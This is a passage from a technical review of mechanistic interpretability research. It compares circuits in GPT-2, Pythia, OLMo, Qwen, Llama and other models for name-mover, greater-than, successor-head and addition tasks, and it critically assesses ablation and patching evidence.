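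Head 15.18 attends to names in one task and digits in another, so it probably has a more general function than moving names, though on IOI sentences alone it could easily be mistaken for a name mover. Li and Subramani examined only its attention, on 16 prompts per task, and didn't test what it writes.

Li and Subramani argue that circuits can share components without sharing an algorithm, and they mention the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. Their objection applies less to that study, which left MLPs out of both circuits and tested how the heads connect.

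The choice of method also affects the circuit. Li and Subramani scored components with two methods, and the circuits these found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. Overlap is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuits for two *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56 under the first method. A mismatch between two models' circuits is therefore hard to interpret if researchers found them with different methods.

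### Heads, neurons and sparse features

If whole heads and MLP blocks are too general, smaller units might separate the tasks better. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number. A sparse autoencoder divides up the activations in another way. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called sparse features, from a large dictionary.

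Li and Subramani compared all three kinds of unit in Gemma-2-2B. The last column gives the specificity gap as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

| Unit | Number in the model | Reuse across examples | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Sparse features | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

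Neurons and features are much more specific to a task, but few of them recur from one example to the next. Feature circuits are about as specific as neuron circuits and a tenth of the size. However, features are hard to compare between models because each model needs its own autoencoders.

IOI was an exception in this model. Ablating its circuit did hardly more damage than ablating a random set of the same size, whichever unit the researchers used. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the IOI examples, but the correct name became far less probable when they removed each example's own top features.

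Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the template, while the features that select the answer vary between examples. This makes sense if some features stand for particular names, since a feature for "Mary" doesn't help in a sentence about Anna and Tom. A name-mover head can copy any of these names, so heads are a better unit than features for describing what the model does across these sentences.

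Li and Subramani scored heads together with MLP blocks, so heads alone may also be more specific than their results suggest. They also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's, which did little damage for IOI. Other heads may have compensated, as they do in GPT-2 small when researchers remove the name movers.

### Which claims survive a change of wording

A claim that two models contain the same type of component doesn't depend on the wording of the IOI prompts if the test uses other text.

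The same heads matter in GPT-2 small on standard, DoubleIO and TripleIO sentences, so claims about their causal role hold up fairly well within that model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of head, which represents the task the model has to do. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for two styles of prompt. It is less certain that a model depends on a head just as strongly when the wording changes. Xu's ablations used only the standard wording, so the most important type of head in each model might change with another template.

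A claim about the algorithm is safest when it describes only the main steps, as in Tigges and colleagues' tests of Pythia. The exact connections and signals vary with the wording of the prompt even within GPT-2 small, so differences between two models in these details mean little unless they are larger than the variation within each model.

Models that perform similarly on standard sentences can also differ on altered ones. GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B all scored about 99% or more on the standard sentences. On the sentences with an extra clause about Mary, GPT-2 small scored 68.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 100% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.8%. The larger models must choose more reliably between two repeated names. Rai and colleagues found circuits for these sentences but didn't identify what the individual heads do, so the larger models could be using a better version of the same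 mechanism or a different one.

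## Comparing and continuing numbers: the greater-than circuit and successor heads

A model can complete an IOI sentence by copying the right name from the prompt, but copying isn't enough to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", because any number above 32 is a sensible answer and none of them appears in the sentence. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences and found that the MLPs in its last layers perform most of the computation. That makes the circuit harder to compare across models, because researchers have much better tests for recognising heads than for recognising MLPs.

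### How GPT-2 small chooses a later year

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "1732" into two tokens, "17" and "32", so after the second "17" the model has to predict a two-digit number. Hanna and colleagues generated sentences with 120 nouns, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", and start years from the 1100s to the 1700s. They left out years that the tokenizer keeps as a single token, such as 1700, because the token "17" is never followed by "00" in ordinary text.

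Let $YY$ be the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ the probability that the model gives to the two-digit number $y$. The main measure is the probability difference,

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y,$$

which ranges from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences. Since the two sums can't add up to more than 1, the model gave impossible end years at most about 9% of the probability on average.

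A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score on this measure without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure, cutoff sharpness ($p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$), on which that model would score zero for nearly every start year. GPT-2 small scored 0.06, which is low because it spreads its probability over many years, but the probabilities clearly jump at the start year. They fall again 15 to 20 years later. Hanna and colleagues think the later fall reflects how long wars and dynasties usually last in the training text.

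The circuit was found by path patching with altered sentences in which the start year ends in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01, and the model makes more mistakes. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effect on the logits.

An MLP at the final "17" has no direct access to earlier positions, so attention heads have to copy "32" there. Head 9.1 does this for the MLP in layer 9, and heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 do it for the MLP in layer 8. These heads attend from the final "17" to the start year. When the researchers projected the heads' outputs onto the unembedding vectors, the start year's score rose most. Although "32" would be a wrong answer, writing it into the residual stream at the final position makes it available to the MLPs. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then raise the scores of the years after it,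 and the MLP in layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the first fifty.

Two of these heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also the main induction heads in the IOI circuit. This makes sense because the sentence ends with a repeated token. The first "17" came just before "32", so at the second "17" an induction head attends to "32" and predicts it again. In most text that prediction would be useful by itself, but here the MLPs turn it into a range of later years.

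Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving it the original sentences while everything outside it got the 01 sentences. The probability difference was 0.727, about 89% of the full model's, and the cutoff was slightly sharper than in the full model. When they swapped the inputs, the probability difference fell to −0.366. The model behaved as though the war had started in 1701, giving more probability to early years, most of them before the real start.

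The 89% covers only the later part of the computation. The circuit tested begins at the seven heads, which still received their normal input from the layers below, so the result doesn't show how the heads locate the start year. The researchers extend the circuit back to the input tokens in an appendix. The 89% figure also isn't directly comparable with the faithfulness figure for IOI, which Wang and colleagues measured differently.

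The researchers also found that some related tasks that require a greater number activate the same circuit, even with a different sentence template. They conclude that GPT-2 small has more than a memorised list of dates but less than a general ability to compare numbers.

The MLPs are the least understood part of the greater-than circuit. Attention patterns show where a head reads from, but MLPs have no equivalent. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses the greater-than task to test cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. These networks learn to describe a model's computation as interactions between a small number of features. The task is a useful test because its circuit relies heavily on MLPs and already has a published account to check against.

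### What the Pythia study adds

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tested the greater-than task in Pythia models, using 200 sentences and the same 01 alteration. Every model above 160 million parameters learned the task at about the same rate.

The timing fits the GPT-2 account, in which induction heads carry the start year forward. Induction heads appeared in most models' circuits soon after two billion training tokens, and the models began completing years correctly immediately afterwards. But models learn many things early in training, so these two changes may have little to do with each other.

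Tigges and colleagues say they used path patching to confirm that Pythia's circuits contain the expected types of head. However, they give a detailed step-by-step breakdown only for IOI, and they left MLPs out of their analysis of component types because so little is known about what MLPs do in general. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs do the comparison. The study therefore supports a shared type of component with some shared causal role, but it doesn't test the comparison step.

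The number of components in the circuit grew with model size more clearly than for IOI. The correlation was 0.9, and with six model sizes, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in seventy. As with IOI, the averages include early checkpoints, so the exact figure isn't reliable. Still, the larger Pythia models probably use more components for a task that the 160M model performs about as well as they do.

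### Removing the heads that attend to the start year

In Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the start year. We'd expect these heads to move information about the year to the end of the sentence. All three models began with 99.6% accuracy. An answer counts as correct if the model's top prediction is a two-digit number greater than the last two digits of the start year. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing each group of heads.

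| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that attend to the start year | −68.6 | −0.6 | −4.6 |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Previous-token heads | 0.0 | −0.2 | −6.0 |

The result for Pythia is one of the clearest in Xu's study. Removing any of ten random sets of heads from the same layers did no damage, so the 69-point drop isn't a general effect of losing five heads.

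Removing the five heads reduced accuracy only slightly in OLMo and OLMoE, but it had a larger effect on the logit difference, which Xu also measured. This is the average logit of the years after the start year minus the average logit of the years before it. It fell by 1.98 in OLMo, from 5.0, and by 2.33 in OLMoE, from 4.8. By this measure, OLMo lost about 40% of its preference for later years and OLMoE almost half. Heads that attend to the start year therefore matter in all three models, and Xu rightly warns that accuracy alone can hide this.

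A model can also score well on accuracy while ignoring the start year, which is the weakness that cutoff sharpness was meant to catch. The start years in Xu's sentences end in 88 at most, so a model that always answered "95" would score 100%. Suppose that neither Pythia nor OLMo could use the start year after Xu removed the heads, and that Pythia then answered with a number in the middle of the century while OLMo answered with a late one. Pythia's accuracy would fall sharply and OLMo's would hardly change, even if they had depended on the heads equally. Xu doesn't report what the models answered after the removal, so this could explain part of the gap between them. Another possibility is that OLMo has other heads that carry the year.

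Of the five heads in Pythia, 7.0 is an induction head on repeated random tokens, while 4.1 mainly attends to the start of the text. The model's strongest induction head, 4.4, isn't among the five, and removing the induction heads as a group lowered accuracy by less than a point. Pythia 1B therefore doesn't seem to depend on induction heads alone to bring the year forward. GPT-2 small may not either, since only some of the seven heads in its circuit are known induction heads.

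Xu's results for OLMoE show only that previous-token heads and task-specific heads both contribute to the greater-than computation. Xu also concludes that the model builds this computation on the previous-token heads, because removing them lowered performance by 6.0 points, while removing the task-specific heads lowered it by 4.6. But that gap is small, and the logit difference fell slightly more without the task-specific heads (2.33) than without the previous-token heads (2.21). The comparison is also uneven because it involved eight previous-token heads and only five task-specific ones.

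Like the Pythia study, this experiment removed only heads. Nobody has yet shown whether late MLPs in Pythia, OLMo or OLMoE raise the scores of all later years, as they do in GPT-2 small. In OLMoE, a researcher would also have to find out which of the 64 experts in each layer do this, and whether the same experts do so for every start year.

### Asking whether one number is greater than another

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of comparison in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". Each model was right at least 98% of the time.

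The researchers swapped the two numbers to turn a question with the answer "No" into one with the answer "Yes". They then ran the model on the "No" question while giving one head the output it had produced on the "Yes" question. If $z$ is the model's score for the answer, the effect of the head is

$$\frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{No}}}{z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the head made no difference, and a value of 1 means this head alone was enough to change the answer completely.

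They also looked at which layer the answer becomes visible in. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the "Yes" and "No" questions form separate groups along the first two directions, the answer is visible at that layer.

| Model | Layers | Strongest heads | Next head | First layer whose input shows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
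| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 (0.32), 17.11 (0.28) | 15.9 (0.17) | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 (0.37), 24.7 (0.20) | 24.0 (0.07) | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 (0.33) | 23.0 (0.17) | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 (0.22) | 20.1 (0.13) | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 15.4 (0.23) | 13.21 (0.09) | 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 25.8 (0.08) | 38.14 (0.07) | 18 (partly) |

(The running text gives the Qwen2.5-7B head as 18.5, but the full ranking and the plots have 18.15.)

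In each Qwen model, the answer becomes visible just after the layer with the strongest heads, about two thirds of the way through the network. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads create the signal. In Llama and Gemma, the answer is at least partly visible much earlier, about two fifths of the way through, and the strongest head comes later. They infer that the heads in Llama and Gemma only pass on or amplify a signal that many components have already produced.

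Qwen2.5-3B has the most detailed circuit. Head 20.12 sends information to heads 24.5 and 24.7. Head 24.5 contributes most to a neuron in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 contributes most to a neuron in layer 31 that promotes "No". Adding the main direction of either head's output to the model's activations shifted the preference for "Yes" over "No" in proportion to the amount added and often flipped the answer, which shows that the model uses these heads' output.

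This doesn't show that heads 24.5 and 24.7 do the comparing. The first two principal components capture only the largest sources of variation, so the answer could already be present before layer 24 along a direction with less variation. Head 20.12 also sends the two heads something that changes the answer, so relevant information is there by layer 20. The model might also compare the numbers at an earlier token, such as the question mark, and use 24.5 and 24.7 to copy the result to the end of the prompt. An analysis of the final position alone would then make the heads appear to have created the result. To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether the answer is visible at the earlier tokens.

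### How different are Qwen, Llama and Gemma?

Bhardia and colleagues give two reasons for separating Qwen from the other families, but only one holds for Llama. The other, that no head in Llama or Gemma stands out sharply, is true only of Gemma, whose top three heads have nearly equal scores. Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as much as the next one, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers traced connections between heads only in the Qwen models because they saw no clear set of heads to start from in Llama or Gemma, though head 15.4 in Llama would have been a reasonable starting point.

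The Qwen models also resemble each other less than the paper suggests. It describes the split into a "Yes" route and a "No" route as consistent across the family, but gives neuron results only for the two smallest models. The strongest connection between heads scores 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B. The list of connections for Qwen3-4B includes head 22.6 instead of 22.5. This may be a misprint, but if the experiment used the wrong head, its very small effects (0.02 at most) are not evidence about the circuit.

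The other reason, that the answer is visible earlier in Llama and Gemma, is better supported. This difference could come from model family, but it could also come from size or training, since Llama and Gemma were the two largest models and both were trained to follow instructions. Tokenization might also help explain the result for Llama, though not for Gemma. The token positions in the paper imply that a four-digit number is split into two tokens in Llama and into single digits in Qwen and Gemma. Llama's first token would then contain several digits, so the comparison might be settled sooner.

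All six models were sensitive to the first digit of each number, or to the token containing it. This is a weak form of agreement, because the task almost requires it. If the numbers are spread evenly between 1000 and 9999, the first digits differ in about eight pairs out of nine, and in those pairs they are enough to determine which number is larger.

These results don't show whether large models share GPT-2 small's circuit, because the tasks differ. Completing a year means raising the scores of a whole range of numbers, and an induction head can help because the century appears twice. A yes-or-no question requires one answer, so repeating an earlier number wouldn't help. Bhardia and colleagues chose the yes-or-no format partly to avoid induction-like behaviour. GPT-2 small relies on late MLPs to complete years and Qwen2.5-3B seems to rely on two late heads to answer yes-or-no questions,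 but a single model might well use both mechanisms, depending on the task. The obvious next experiment is to test Qwen, Llama and Gemma on the year-completion sentence about the war.

### Successor heads

Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", do a simpler job than the greater-than circuit, and researchers can recognise them from their weights. Gould, Ong and colleagues first found them in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, and then in larger models (*Successor Heads*, 2023).

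The test works like the copy score for name movers, except that the head has to produce the next item instead of the same one. The vector for "Monday" goes through the MLP in the first layer, since later heads read tokens after that MLP has processed them, and then through the head's own matrices and the unembedding. For the whole vocabulary at once, this gives a table

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

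where $W_E$ contains the token vectors, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. If the head is a successor head, the entry for "Monday" and "Tuesday" should be larger than the entry for "Monday" and any other item.

Tigges and colleagues rebuilt this test for Pythia, using days of the week, months, and numbers written as digits and as words. A head's score is the share of items for which it raises the correct successor more than any other item in the list, so a head could score well even if it raised an unrelated word even more.

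The test needs no prompt, so it works the same way on any transformer of this general design. This makes successor heads easier to compare between models than S-inhibition heads. But like the copy score, the test can show only that models have the same type of component.

Gould and colleagues found what they call mod-10 features. "Mod 10" refers to the remainder after dividing by ten, which for a whole number is its last digit, so 3, 13 and 23 count as the same. With features like these, a head can use one rule, from "ends in 3" to "ends in 4", for many numbers instead of storing a separate rule for each. It would still need other information to get the tens digit right, particularly when going from 39 to 40.

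Tigges and colleagues treat successor heads as part of the greater-than circuit in Pythia. A head that attends to "32" and raises the probability of "33" helps, because 33 is a valid answer. It would also sharpen the cutoff between the years before and after the start year. But it can't explain the whole behaviour, since the model also has to raise the probability of later years such as 34, 40 and 45. In GPT-2 small the MLPs do this, relying mostly on heads that repeat the start year rather than increase it.

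Successor heads appeared in the Pythia circuits at about the same time as induction heads. Later in training, the total successor score of the heads in the circuit declined, while performance on greater-than stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been doing the job, each with a larger effect. The models may also have come to depend less on successor heads.

In Pythia-160M, head 5.9 was the main successor head for most of training, but it lost this behaviour towards the end, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model has 12 layers, so the role moved from the middle of the network to the last layer within a single training run. Finding a successor head at a different depth in another model is therefore not evidence that the mechanism differs.

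### Continuing a series in three models

Xu tested whether models depend on successor heads when they continue a series. Each of the 118 prompts listed five days, months, ordinals or numbers, and the model had to give the next item. Pythia 1B answered 78.8% correctly, OLMo 1B 80.5% and OLMoE 76.3%. The table shows the change in percentage points after removing heads, with the standard deviation over ten random sets.

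| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected as successor heads | −38.1 | −80.5 | −1.7 |
| Five random heads from the same layers | −21.0 ± 29.5 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

OLMo had the most striking drop, getting every prompt wrong without the five heads, but all five are in layer 0, and removing five random heads from that layer was nearly as bad. The drop in Pythia is also well within the range seen when random heads were removed. Xu acknowledges that heads in the first layer do so much basic processing that this kind of control is weak.

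The way Xu chose the heads is a more basic problem. Gould and colleagues identify a successor head by its output, while Xu screened for heads that attend from the last item in the series to itself. Many heads with other functions would also do this, especially in the first layer. The top head selected in Pythia, head 3.5, doesn't fit the criterion, since it gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one.

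The heads in OLMo can't be successor heads of the kind Gould and colleagues describe. Their test passes each token through the first MLP before the head reads it. In OLMo, the attention heads of layer 0 run before that MLP, so they never receive its output. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether OLMo or OLMoE has successor heads, or what effect removing such heads would have. Running the weight test on all three models would take little computation and would settle the first question.

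Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 57.6 points in OLMoE and 28.0 in Pythia. General damage probably doesn't explain OLMoE's drop, because removing the same heads lowered its accuracy on greater-than by only 6 points and raised it on IOI. A previous-token head could help by recording that "Thursday" came after "Wednesday", which later components could use to distinguish a series from a lone mention of Thursday. Xu didn't test this, and a successor head could still do the final step.

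Xu proposes from these results that mixture-of-experts models, which like OLMoE use only some of their MLPs for each token, build many tasks on top of previous-token heads. These heads had the largest effect on OLMoE's accuracy in three of the four tasks: greater-than, continuing a series, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. The greater-than result is too close to be strong evidence. On the cities task, removing these heads also lowered accuracy by 32 points in OLMo, which has ordinary MLPs, compared with 38 in OLMoE. The main evidence for a special role in mixture-of-experts models is therefore one task, continuing a series, in one model. Xu presents the idea as a hypothesis and names Mixtral and DBRX, two larger mixture-of-experts models, as the next ones to test.

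## Addition, from one-layer models to Llama

An addition problem has only one right answer, unlike the task of naming a year after 1732, which has dozens. The model therefore has to compute the exact number as well as its rough size. Researchers have variously described transformers as adding angles, applying thousands of narrow rules, or looking up the last digit in a memorised table. These may be different mechanisms in different models, or different descriptions of one mechanism.

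### Adding angles in a one-layer transformer

The most complete account of addition comes from a toy model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so sums start again from 0 when they reach 113, as hours do at 12. They trained it on 30% of all pairs of numbers. The model first memorised these pairs, and it learned to add pairs it hadn't seen only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

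The trained model represents each number as an angle. If there were only ten numbers, 0 to 9, spaced 36° apart on a circle, 7 would be at 252° and 5 at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. This is correct, since 7 + 5 = 12 and 12 ends in 2.

The model doesn't have the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

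$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y.$$

For 252° and 180°, the cosine of the sum is (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31 and the sine is 0.95, which gives an angle of 72°. The model then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and 72°. The number 2, at 72°, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.81, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

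With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is almost a tie. The model therefore uses five circles and goes round them at different speeds. On circle $k$, each step from one number to the next covers $k/113$ of a full turn, and the score for answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\},$$

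where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each circle. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five.

This formula explains 95% of the variance in the model's logits. Removing the five frequencies from the model reduced its performance to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues found that models with other depths and moduli use broadly the same method. Because the researchers could check the formula against every pair of inputs, it has stronger support than most circuits found in pretrained models.

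### A second method on the same circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that toy models don't all add this way. They found Nanda and colleagues' method, which they call the Clock, in a standard one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 59. When they held the attention weights constant across inputs, the model learned a different method, the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles. On the circle of ten, the midpoint between 7 and 5 is at an angle of 216°. The midpoint between 0 and 2 is at 36°, the opposite direction, so both midpoints are on one line through the centre. The midpoint of every other pair whose sum ends in 2 is on the same line. Each final digit has its own line, so the model only has to find which line the midpoint is on.

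This fails when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 7, although the sums are 7 and 9. On a circle of 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but the midpoint of a nearly opposite pair is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. The scores for one circle, where $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, reflect this:

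$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a circle. In the model with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits for each of the three main circles, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The model got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, since pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

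Zhong and colleagues argue that the Clock needs multiplication, which attention can perform, while the Pizza needs only an absolute value, which an MLP can compute easily. Small changes in the training settings or the starting weights could switch a model from one method to the other. Some models ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others used no circles. Both methods begin with numbers on a circle, so we can't tell which one a larger model uses just by finding such a circle in it.

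### Rough size and last digit in GPT-2 XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that a language model puts numbers on circles even for ordinary addition, where it has no obvious reason to, since ordinary addition doesn't wrap round. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, which it learned with 99.7% accuracy, and converted each layer's output into scores for all possible answers. Plotted against the answer, these scores were mostly a sum of a few waves, which the researchers call Fourier features. The fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

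On the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", for example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. Most MLPs also raised the scores of numbers close to 108, the correct answer. Slow waves like this give the approximate size of the answer, and fast waves separate it from neighbouring numbers.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered the slow or the fast waves out of the model's layers. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

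| Filtered layers | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum and attention mainly computes its last digit.

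The evidence for the MLPs' role is stronger than the evidence for attention's. Filtering the fast waves out of the MLPs as well as attention lowered accuracy from 78% to 27%, so the MLPs must also help with the last digit. But attention heads have to carry the two numbers to the final position, so filtering their output could remove information the MLPs need and make attention look as if it did the calculation.

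The Fourier features came from pretraining. When the researchers trained the same architecture on addition alone, it reached 94.4% accuracy without developing these features, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54% when trained from scratch, but it reached 100% in all five training runs when the researchers gave it GPT-2's pretrained number vectors and kept them fixed.

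Zhou and colleagues also examined GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and the smaller Phi-2, without fine-tuning either. Layers in both models showed waves with similar periods, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. The internals of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 aren't public, so the researchers could examine only their errors, which were also mostly multiples of 10. Such errors are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a person who forgets to carry makes the same kind of mistake.

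### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for a specific shape in the pretrained models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning them. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, these models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively.

They modelled the residual stream at a number $a$ as a fixed matrix $C$ applied to nine quantities, which are the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods:

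$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]^{\!\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call a line combined with four circles a helix. On the circle with period 10, the number 36 has the same position as 6, 16 and 26. On the circle with period 100, each number from 0 to 99 has its own position, but neighbours are only 3.6° apart.

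For 36 + 59, the period-10 angles, 216° and 324°, add up to a full turn plus 180°, the position of numbers that end in 5. The period-100 angles, 129.6° and 212.4°, add up to 342°, the position of 95. The period-100 result would be enough if the model could read it precisely, but a small error would give 94 or 96. The period-10 result corrects such errors because neighbouring digits are 36° apart on its circle.

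To test whether the models use this shape, the researchers ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the residual stream at that number with the point on the fitted helix for the right one. They measured how much the right answer's logit rose. For comparison, they inserted the actual residual stream vector for the right number, and an approximation of that vector made from the nine main directions of variation. The table gives the largest effect at any layer.

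| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the actual vector's effect. It did better than the nine main directions, even though those are chosen to capture as much variation as possible. The fit also worked on numbers left out of the fitting, while a helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no effect. On three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the nine directions, so the models' number vectors probably contain something more that these tasks need.

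Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the rest of the computation in GPT-J, where the last position contains a helix for the sum. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to that position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits. Twenty of the 448 heads account for 84% of the heads' total effect. Eleven of these move the two numbers to the last position, five write the sum to the output, and four do some of both.

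GPT-J's five output heads suggest another reason to doubt that attention calculates the last digit in GPT-2 XL. These heads contribute directly to the right answer, but earlier MLPs have already computed it. Zhou and colleagues' filters wouldn't distinguish heads that calculate the last digit from heads that pass it on.

About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to get 80% of the problems right. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with sums of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance, so the waves describe much of the inputs but leave a good part unexplained.

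The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They think the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, as in the Clock, but acknowledge that other methods are possible. They also tested whether a failure to carry explained why most of GPT-J's numerical errors were 10 too high or 10 too low. If it did, answers that were 10 too low should have occurred mainly when the last digits added up to ten or more. They didn't, so the researchers attribute the errors to the way later layers read the helix.

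### Thousands of neurons with narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a conclusion that seems incompatible with this. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and argue that these models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. The heuristics are many independent rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely.

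In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer there. This circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. To measure it, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, then divided the logit of the right answer by the highest logit. They used only problems that the model could solve, so the score doesn't cover problems it gets wrong.

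Within each of these later MLPs, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180. On "226 − 68 =", it raises the scores of numbers in that range, including the right answer, 158. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, or when both numbers are the same.

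Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into such types automatically. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the rule predicted at least about 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The threshold is fairly loose, and a neuron could belong to several types, so 91% doesn't mean that the rules describe these neurons precisely.

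Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from other rules. These experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter for the problems they respond to.

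The rules also help explain failures. Problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' total support for the right answer was a little lower.

In Pythia-6.9B, the researchers followed the neurons through training from the first checkpoint that could do arithmetic well. On average across the earlier checkpoints, the rules present at the end of training already accounted for 79% of the effect of all rules. The researchers found no sign that the model had first used a different method.

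### Two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features stand in for the model's MLPs.

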